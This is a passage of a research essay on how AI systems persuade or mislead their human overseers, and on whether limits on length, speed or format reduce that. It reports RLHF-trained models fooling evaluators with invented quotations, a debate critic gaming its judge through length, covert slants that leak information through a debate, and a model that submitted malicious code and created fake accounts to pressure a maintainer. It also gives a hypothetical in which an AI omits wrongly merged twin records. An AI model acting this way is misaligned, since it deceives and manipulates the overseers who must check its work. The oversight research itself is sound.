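The restricted AI shifted agreement by 4.2 percentage points less than the unrestricted one (plausible range 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, plausible range about −1.7 to 1.7).

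Cutting the AI's text by 83%, from 294 words to 51, reduced its persuasive effect by only 30%, from 13.9 pp to about 9.7 pp. If the same held for the hospital AI, the limit would take it from being more persuasive than anyone in the experiment to being about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. It would still be a formidable opponent for an overseer working alone.

Participants averaged 6.4 exchanges with the slower, restricted AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted one, so the restricted AI still delivered about 330 words per conversation. That is about twenty times the 100 bits that Christiano considers unsafe, which makes the experiment's limit much looser than those discussed in the boxing literature.

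The 51 words were also an average and not a cap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed a requested length only loosely, some overshooting and others undershooting. They corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day. If $E$ is the average they wanted, $M_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of conversations already collected, the next target was

$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

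A model that had averaged 60 words by the halfway point would get a target of $(51 - 30)/0.5 = 42$ words for the second half. This adjustment is enough for an experiment that compares averages, but an overseer needs protection from each message. The hospital would have to enforce its limit with software that rejects messages that are too long, because asking the AI to be brief doesn't reliably work.

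### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the limit worked mainly by reducing the number of facts the AI could present. They used an automated system to extract every fact-checkable claim from the conversations and check it by web search. "The trial run moved 40,000 records" is such a claim, while "this is the responsible choice" is not. The limit cut *claim density*, the number of these claims a persuader makes in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12.

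| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 51 | 83% |
| Words per conversation | about 1,900 | about 330 | 83% |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | 68% |
| Shift in agreement | 13.9 pp | 9.7 pp | 30% |

The length limit reduced the number of claims proportionally less than the number of words, because the AI made roughly one claim every 27 words under the limit and one every 52 words without it. Some of the text that a length limit removes is padding, and removing it does little to make the AI less persuasive.

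Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Under the limit, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

Across the human and AI groups, the logarithm of claim density also accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive impact ($R^2 = 0.89$). After adjusting for claim density, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. But a high $R^2$ is easier to get from a handful of group averages than from thousands of individuals, and the groups differed in much besides the number of claims. Judging by the gain from coaching, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. They were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made twelve, so something other than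 the number of claims must have helped them.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also found that conversation persuades more than a static message, provides stronger support. The researchers had 19 models argue about 707 political issues, randomly assigned each AI one of eight persuasion strategies, and counted 466,769 checkable claims. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Strategies from psychology, such as storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than facts, and some were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

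In that study, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive impact across all conditions, and 75% among models that received their general training from companies such as OpenAI. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so a strategy that produced more claims might have persuaded people for another reason.

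At that slope of 0.30 pp per claim, removing 25 claims in the newer experiment should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 pp, but the effect fell by only 4.2 pp. The gap could arise because the first few claims in a conversation persuade more than the thirtieth, or because the experiments used different models and issues.

### More claims, and more false ones

True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the newer experiments, so a length limit probably reduces both rather than singling out the false ones. The 2025 study's most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or nearly seven false claims. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim.

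The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it became no more persuasive. When they told a version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under a different instruction.

The hospital overseer is far more likely to check all of the AI's claims if there are twelve than if there are 37. If each claim takes her five minutes, twelve take an hour and 37 take about three. A limit could therefore make her judgement more accurate even if the AI's remaining claims are no more truthful. Persuasion scores don't measure this benefit, and the experiments can't show how large it is because participants had little reason to check anything.

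### When more information doesn't persuade

Other researchers have had less success telling models to use facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to use information, the same one Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025. Their two experiments had 19,145 American participants and covered immigration and the minimum wage.

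In the first experiment, the information instruction made no difference on average. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 appeared slightly more persuasive with it, but the differences could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 was clearly less persuasive with it, moving only 12.7% of people to its side, compared with 17.1% under the plain instruction. From both experiments together, Chen and colleagues conclude that the information instruction makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less so.

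This finding is a serious problem for the idea that packing in more claims always makes text more persuasive, but less of a problem for the case for a length limit. An instruction to use information can also change a model's tone, its choice of arguments and how well it responds to the other person, and the model may handle some of these badly. The restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study kept the same strategy but had less room. Still, the two findings together suggest that what a limit removes depends on the model. If a model weakens its case by piling up facts, a length limit could make it more persuasive.

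Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found something similar in *Personalized to Persuade* when they varied style. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city threatened by flooding, where experts recommended a budget to cover the risks of a new barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then questioned an AI assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant always used the same prepared arguments, but it added praise and emojis for some participants, analogies from their job or hobbies for others, and both or neither for the rest.

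The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Each of its answers was a sentence, three bullet points and a closing sentence that encouraged people to reconsider. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but adding both restored it to roughly the level of the plain version. The analogies lengthened the answers by about 21 words without adding anything about the budget, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that they diluted the arguments. These results show that a brisk, impersonal format is no protection, but they aren't evidence against limiting the amount of argument, which never varied. In all four groups, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The study had no group that reconsidered without the assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

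### How much would a tighter limit do?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one restricted version, so the effect of a tighter limit is a matter of extrapolation. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims $c$, a line through the two AI versions gives

$$\text{shift in pp} \approx 9.7 + 3.73 \ln\left(\frac{c}{12}\right)$$

On this line, each halving of the number of claims reduces the AI's effect on agreement by about 2.6 pp. Another reasonable line, through the unrestricted AI and the uncoached debaters, is much flatter, at about 1.5 pp per halving. The uncoached debaters made about three claims per conversation and shifted agreement by 8.3 pp.

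| Claims per conversation | Shift on the line through the two AI versions | Shift on the line through debaters and unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 pp | 11.4 pp |
| 6 | 7.1 pp | 9.8 pp |
| 3 | 4.5 pp | 8.3 pp |
| 2 | 3.0 pp | 7.4 pp |
| 1 | 0.4 pp | 5.9 pp |

Below twelve claims, neither line is based on measurements of an AI. Both show tighter limits reducing persuasion further, but by very different amounts. With a single claim, the AI would keep practically none of its original influence according to one line and over 40% according to the other. The first line assumes that an AI has nothing to offer but facts. The second assumes that it could use three claims as well as a champion debater does, which seems the safer assumption for a hospital to plan around.

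Both lines may also be a poor guide to an overseer's decisions. People's views on pensions or immigration rest on many considerations, so one more fact rarely settles the matter. But the decision to migrate patient records may depend on only one or two facts, such as whether the backups passed their tests. If the overseer believes the AI about those, the AI doesn't need the other 35.

### Was it the length or the delay?

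The restricted AI both wrote less and replied more slowly, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Participants spent nearly ten minutes of each conversation waiting, and may have used the time to think of objections or lost interest in the argument. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people trusted virtual agents less and were less willing to continue talking to them when replies came slowly. The delay alone could therefore have reduced the AI's influence.

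There is little evidence on the effect of length alone. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied only the maximum length of an AI's arguments and found that longer ones were usually more persuasive, but the audience was other language models. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how people's priorities in life shifted after a conversation with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The median first reply ranged from 87 words for Gemini to 191 for Claude, but the number of words people received didn't predict how far their priorities shifted. That comparison included only about 150 people and a narrow range of lengths, so it could have missed a modest effect.

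The ratings of argument strength and learning suggest that the length limit, rather than the delay, made the AI less persuasive, since a delay doesn't remove any arguments. If so, the hospital could save the overseer's time by limiting the length of messages but delivering them immediately. Comparing an AI that is only brief with one that is only slow would settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment.

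The limit also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on the rating scale. This is another complication because people treat human and artificial opponents differently. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Participants in pilot studies had described AI as having positions that no argument could shift, so people may have seen little point in arguing with it.

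If short, slow replies made participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study suspect they were talking to a human, that suspicion may have led them to argue back more. Part of the 30% reduction would then come from participants mistaking the AI for a human. The hospital overseer knows she is dealing with an AI, so limiting the length and speed of its replies might reduce its influence on her by less than 30%.

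The AI's instructions are another difference. Hackenburg and colleagues told the restricted AI to persuade by providing information, a strategy that needs more space than most. An AI that knew about the limit and could choose its own strategy might be more persuasive with one vivid example. An AI that wasn't trying to persuade anyone might lose much less influence under a limit, because it had less to begin with.

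### One message or a conversation

A rule can also limit interactivity by allowing the AI only one message. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message and others had a conversation with the same model.

| Model | 200-word message | Conversation | Share of the effect lost without conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 9.0 pp | 33% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | 10.5 pp | 34% |

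Replacing the conversation with a single message thus reduced the AI's persuasiveness about as much as limiting length and speed did in the later experiment. The two reductions may overlap, however, because the single message also gave people less to read. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and almost certainly contained far more than 200 words. The comparison therefore shows the overall effect a one-message rule would have, but not how much of it comes from preventing replies.

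Smaller studies have found no advantage for conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) as the contrasting case. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that extended conversations with a bot worked no better than one basic argument. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 Hebrew speakers changed their opinions both after static text and after live chats on Telegram.

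*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight experimental conditions that used a single message with four that used a conversation, and found no significant difference in how persuasive AI was relative to humans. But the gap between AI and humans can stay the same if conversation makes both more persuasive. With only twelve conditions, the analysis also couldn't rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The 2025 experiments were much larger and compared the formats directly, so their result deserves more weight.

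In a conversation, the overseer can raise objections, but the AI can also answer them. MIT Sloan describes a study of dozens of consultants who tried to validate a language model's output. When they questioned the output, the model first flooded the conversation with statistics supporting its original conclusion. A length limit would restrain such a reply. Allowing the AI only one message would prevent it, but the overseer would then have to find the answers to her objections elsewhere.

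### Lasting effects and actions

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. A waiting period before the overseer decides would therefore have to be very long to reduce persuasion as much as a length limit does.

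Spreading persuasion over many weeks may be less effective than concentrating it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested an assistant that covertly promoted a universal basic income during ordinary use. The assistant had little effect over eight weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,406 people, one open conversation on the subject shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations. One possible reason for the difference is that the covert persuasion seldom occurred. The hospital AI wouldn't be limited in this way, because its overseer is there to discuss the migration.

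An overseer's actions matter more than her beliefs, and the density of claims in an AI's text is a poor guide to how it will affect those actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to changes in their attitudes but not to whether they signed. The effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated across models and strategies.

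Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment also measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 17 pence and the canvassers by 6 pence. The AI had no limit on length or speed, so the 30% reduction applies only to people's stated opinions. A limit that reduces how many facts an AI can present might have less effect on its ability to get a signature than on its ability to change opinions.

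## Do these findings apply to people whose job is to oversee an AI?

Most people in the persuasion experiments were members of the public who lost nothing if a chatbot changed their mind about pensions or packaging. The woman who approves the hospital AI's plans differs from them in at least five ways, some of which make her easier to persuade and others harder.

| How she differs | Likely effect on the AI's influence over her | Basis |
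|---|---|---|
| She knows the AI may mislead her | Weaker | Partly tested, with little benefit from a warning |
| She has expertise | Weaker where she can check a claim herself | Partly tested, on physicians |
| She judges work, not opinions | Weaker if she can test the work, stronger if one false fact settles the matter | Mostly a guess |
| She deals with the AI for months | Weaker if she catches its errors, stronger if it is nearly always right | Tested over ten quiz questions, otherwise a guess |
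| She depends on the AI for information | Stronger | Mostly a guess |

Experiments that score people against known answers come closer to an overseer's work than opinion surveys do.

### Wrong answers from a few dozen words

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Participants earned money for correct answers and were not allowed to search the web. Some worked alone, and the rest discussed each question in a live text chat with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them. This partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. The researchers told participants that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

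A follow-up experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Persuader | Quiz takers working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

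Claude did this with an average of 70 words per question, about 420 bits at Shannon's rate. The restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment wrote nearly five times as much per conversation. The human persuaders wrote only 14 words per question and still cut accuracy by almost 8 points. Fourteen words carry about 85 bits, which is within the range where Christiano is unsure whether a message could be an attack. He had a more drastic failure in mind than a wrong quiz answer, and persuading someone about a trivia question takes less argument than persuading them about a hospital migration. Even so, an AI limited to a few dozen words can mislead someone who can't look up the facts.

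Length also did little to explain why Claude was more persuasive than the humans. When Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the text together, word count was no longer significant, but words of total certainty such as "completely" were. That analysis was exploratory, and such words may just accompany something else in Claude's style that persuades people. If certainty itself is persuasive, a length limit won't remove it, because a single word can express it.

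The quiz also gives some evidence on repeated exposure. On the first question, participants followed Claude's advice about 13 points more often than a human's, and this lead shrank by about a point per question. The decline came mainly from false advice. The rate at which participants followed it fell by 1.6 points per question, while the rate for true advice showed no significant decline. If the trend was linear, the share of people choosing the wrong answer when Claude argued for it would fall from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. People working alone were wrong 30% of the time, so most, but not all, of the harm would be gone by the tenth question.

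People seem to have learned from catching Claude arguing for a wrong answer. Among those who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while it did so, the rate of following its advice fell from 73% to 61% afterwards. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave them many chances to catch it. If the hospital AI gives sound advice on 99 plans and misleads the overseer on the hundredth, she will have learned to trust it by then. Months of exposure could make her easier to mislead, though nobody in this quiz was in that position.

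### Does a warning help?

An overseer knows from the start that the AI may have aims of its own. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested something similar on 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant chose one book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

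Participants used either a search page or a chatbot that showed its suggestions in a swipeable row. One of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ran the chatbot. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of their guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

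| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Moved them up the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, disclosed persuasion | Did the same, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
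| Chat, concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made a significant difference only when the chatbot tried to persuade participants. In that case, disclosure lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The standard errors are compatible with an effect between no benefit and a reduction of about 12 points, and even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

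This is discouraging, but it probably understates how much a warning would help an overseer. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others, and shoppers lost nothing by ignoring the label. Most participants who had kept their book instead of taking a dollar still kept it after learning exactly what had happened. A hospital that tells its overseer "this AI may want you to approve a harmful plan" gives her a much better reason to be suspicious.

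The version of the chatbot that hid its intent may be closer to what an overseer would face. It was a third less successful than the version that persuaded openly, but only 15% of participants noticed any bias, compared with 22% for the open version. If close scrutiny forces an AI to be subtle, the AI may have less influence on each decision but keep that influence for longer.

### Experts and convincing evidence

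Expertise should protect an overseer by letting her recognise false claims. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 clinical questions. Twenty had at least ten years' experience since their residency. After answering a question alone, each physician read an AI's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own.

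The AI's text raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% overall. After reading it, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
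| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These physicians almost always rejected wrong advice when the evidence looked weak, so they weren't gullible. But most of them gave up a correct answer when a source appeared to back the AI. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder or more ambiguous, and there were only 48 decisions. The AI also wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and one that was could choose its citations to mislead.

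Training people to use AI may not solve this. A summary in NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult GPT-4o while working through six invented cases, and about 70% did. Those whose AI gave advice with serious planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got sound advice. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. The difference in scores also reflects both the harm from bad advice and the lack of good advice, which the trial can't separate.

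A text-only rule would have changed nothing in either experiment, because the AI's output was already text. A tight length limit could have removed the citations, along with both the large benefit and the harm.

### Models trained to win approval

The overseer may also face an AI trained on the approval of people like her. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. If people approve some wrong answers, this training can reward the model for producing more answers like them.

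Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens in practice. They hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Another ten people, students of computing or electronics with programming experience, checked programs written by a model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and could run the programs on their own test cases.

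| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward designed for the task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general-purpose reward | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' actual accuracy. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The evaluators were making an effort, since they spent at least as long on the trained models' output as on the untrained models'.

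Later work has cast doubt on the training half of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

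They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. Wen's team told them that the limited information was a deliberate design choice. The dispute is about whether ordinary training produces misleading text, and the original experiment is now weak evidence on that question. But the evaluators did read the model's text, and it fooled them more often. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in three minutes, so the evaluators depended on the model to learn what was in them, much as the hospital overseer depends on the AI for facts about the migration.

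A newer experiment at Google DeepMind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a length limit can protect a judge from this kind of training. One copy of a model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The critic earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this.

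With the limits in place, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The limits also kept critics from explaining some points fully. Kenton and colleagues used a small language model as the judge, and a human expert may be less impressed by length. Their result is still relevant because the persuasion experiments don't show what happens when an AI has thousands of chances to learn what works on its judge. A length limit that makes only a modest difference to an untrained persuader could matter more against one that has learned to exploit length.

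### Hearing from a second AI

Instead of restricting the AI's output, a hospital could add a second AI that argues against the first. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which two AIs defend opposing answers and a judge picks one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who were not experts in the subject. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison group, the judge questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, which was wrong in half of the prepared cases. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with the single AI.

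The contrast is less reliable than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges and the other about 80, too few to distinguish the 9-point difference in final accuracy from chance. The debate group also happened to start much lower. Results from other experiments are mixed too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues, reviewing older work, note that short debates about reading passages didn't help judges, but that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could draw on a text the judge couldn't see. An overseer who can't inspect everything the AI knows is in a similar position to the judges who couldn't see the text.

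If debate does help, it helps by giving the judge more text. A rule based only on bandwidth would forbid debate, because two debaters with three turns each can write 600 words (about 3,600 bits), twice the length of the unrestricted AI's average message in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

Several judges did better than one. When groups voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A hospital that wants a second opinion might therefore collect independent votes. A cheaper AI might not be a reliable voter, because debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. One small model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

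A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence an overseer's view of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. An AI could win with accurate evidence chosen to hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody had asked about the cause.

They prove a version of this for a formal protocol. One AI reports the probability of each successive bit in a long computation, a second AI may challenge any report, and a weak verifier settles the challenge. Suppose the first AI knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. It can raise every probability by a small amount $\Delta$ if the answer is yes and lower it by $\Delta$ if the answer is no. The shifts pass for ordinary sampling error if

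$$\Delta < \frac{1}{16d}$$

where $d$ is at least 150 and is larger when small errors in the steps have more effect on the final result. Below that size, the AI's chance of winning against an honest challenger stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the value that the computation itself implies. But after $T$ rounds, the record of the debate contains information about the unrelated question that grows at least in proportion to

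$$h \times \min(1, \Delta^2 T)$$

where $h$ is the initial uncertainty about that question in bits. With $d = 150$, the largest undetectable shift is 1/2,400, and $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. That is a very long debate, but each round settles only one bit of a computation.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to the average error over a run of recent rounds, which makes a constant slant visible. Detecting the largest of the otherwise undetectable shifts takes a run of about 256 rounds. Smaller shifts take longer runs, which mean more work for the verifier. The theorems show that checking each statement for accuracy can't guarantee that an AI has conveyed nothing else. They concern only the information in a transcript, so they don't show that reading it would change a person's mind. The leak grows with the number of rounds, so a cap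 on total length would reduce it.

### An engineer and a software maintainer

Two incidents involved people with real responsibilities. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose work included testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, concluded from written conversations that it was sentient. He said so publicly, against his employer's wishes. Google rejected the claim and later fired him.

Lemoine knew he was talking to a language model, had technical training and had dealt with it for months, so he resembles an overseer more than any survey participant does. Text alone was enough for him to form a strong belief about the system and act on its behalf. Unlike the players in the AI-box games, he wasn't playing a role. But there is no sign that LaMDA was pursuing a plan to persuade him, and his own convictions may have mattered more than anything it wrote. Many other people tested the same chatbot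 without reaching his conclusion. One case can't show how often overseers would be persuaded, or whether adding a voice or shortening the replies would have changed how many testers were convinced.

The second incident occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

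A maintainer decides which changes to accept, much as the hospital overseer decides which plans to approve. Several short comments from apparently independent people can make a reviewer feel outnumbered, so the model's tactic required neither a face nor a long message. Limiting the length of each message does nothing to prevent this unless the limit also covers every account the AI can write from. The incident is evidence of what a model will try through a text channel, but weak evidence of how often a maintainer would give in.

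### What carries over, and the missing experiment

The finding that text alone can mislead people applies fairly well to overseers, since it held for paid quiz takers, evaluators who earned more by being right, and experienced physicians. The sizes of the effects don't carry over. Hackenburg and colleagues' limit on length and speed reduced an AI's effect on political opinions by 30%, but that figure doesn't predict how many more bad plans an overseer would catch under the same limit.

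An overseer's dependence on the AI for information is probably the most important of the five differences between her and a survey participant. The physicians resisted wrong advice well when they could see that the evidence didn't support it. An overseer who has time and can check the backup logs herself may be much harder to mislead than the people in these experiments, but one who has only the AI's description of the logs may be easier to mislead, however expert she is.

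No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. A suitable experiment would randomly assign professional reviewers, such as hospital IT managers, to groups. Every group would review the same plans, some sound and some with a serious planted flaw, while an AI tried to get them all approved. One group would see only the plans. The others would also communicate with the AI, each through a different channel: a form with fixed answers, short messages, unlimited text or a video call. The researchers would count the flaws each group caught and the sound plans it wrongly rejected.

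The study wouldn't have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of flaws caught, it would need nearly 400 independent judgements of flawed plans per channel. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, so the number of reviewers depends on how correlated those judgements are. If each reviewer saw 16 flawed plans and the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer was 0.1, each channel would need about 60 reviewers, or 300 for all five groups. That is between six and seven times as many professionals as Chanda and colleagues recruited.

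Half of the reviewers in each group should have access to the underlying records, to test whether independent information matters more than the channel. Some reviewers should continue for months with an AI that is nearly always honest. The AI should also practise in each channel beforehand, because a model that has learned to persuade with 300 words may look harmless at first when it has only 50.

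## How much usefulness does a restricted channel cost?

Any rule that stops an AI from manipulating its overseer may also stop it from telling her something she needs to know. How much she loses depends on the task and on what she can find out without the AI.

Suppose the hospital AI proposes a change to the program that will copy the patient records. The program currently treats two records as one patient only if the name, date of birth and hospital number all match. Staff sometimes mistype the number, which has left about 3,000 patients with two records, so the change would make the program ignore the number. This would fix those duplicates, but it would also merge the records of 14 pairs of different people, most of them newborn twins registered under the same placeholder name. A doctor could then give one twin the other's medication.

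The overseer must approve or reject a 200-line change to a program. She can read those lines and run the program herself, whether or not the AI's channel is restricted.

### One change, four channels

If the AI can converse freely and show figures, it can give an overseer reviewing merged patient records a chart of the merges in each department and answer anything she asks. If she asks about patients who share a name and a birthday, it can list the 14 pairs for her to look up. But it can also design the chart to hide those pairs, or persuade her not to worry about them.

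With only text, she can no longer spot a pattern such as a cluster of merges in the maternity ward at a glance, but she can ask for the same numbers as a table and plot them herself. The loss is small because a program is already text. It would be much larger if the AI were commenting on an X-ray.

If the AI may send only one message of 50 words, the overseer can't ask a follow-up question. An honest AI could still describe the essentials of a new program for merging duplicate patient records in 20 words: "Matches patients by name and birth date only. Removes about 3,000 duplicates. Would wrongly merge 14 pairs, mostly newborn twins." A dishonest AI would leave out the last sentence, and the overseer couldn't tell whether it was deceiving her or had run out of room. To find the wrongly merged twins, she would have to run the program on the old records and compare the results.

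If the AI may only tick "approve" or "reject" on a change it proposed, the overseer learns almost nothing, because it will tick "approve". The form is more useful if she can write her own yes-or-no questions. She learns more from a truthful "yes" to "Can this change merge two different patients' records?" than from 50 words about something else. However, she has to think of the question, and the AI can lie.

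The 50-word message and the two boxes are also less restrictive than they look, because the AI writes the change too. At 40 characters a line, 200 lines contain 8,000 characters, more than 25 times as many as a 50-word message. Code can include comments, which the computer ignores, and the AI could use one to tell her "Checked: no two patients share these details." The hospital could remove comments automatically, but that would make the code harder to understand.

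### The facts that inform are the facts that persuade

The sentence about the 14 pairs would probably influence the overseer most, and it is also the one she most needs. A limit that reduces an AI's influence by removing facts can therefore make its work harder for her to check.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate the effect of facts from the effect of length. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Evidence contradicts many of these theories, so persuading people out of them usually improves their judgement.

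| The AI's instructions | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Persuade, but as briefly as possible | 13.8 |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

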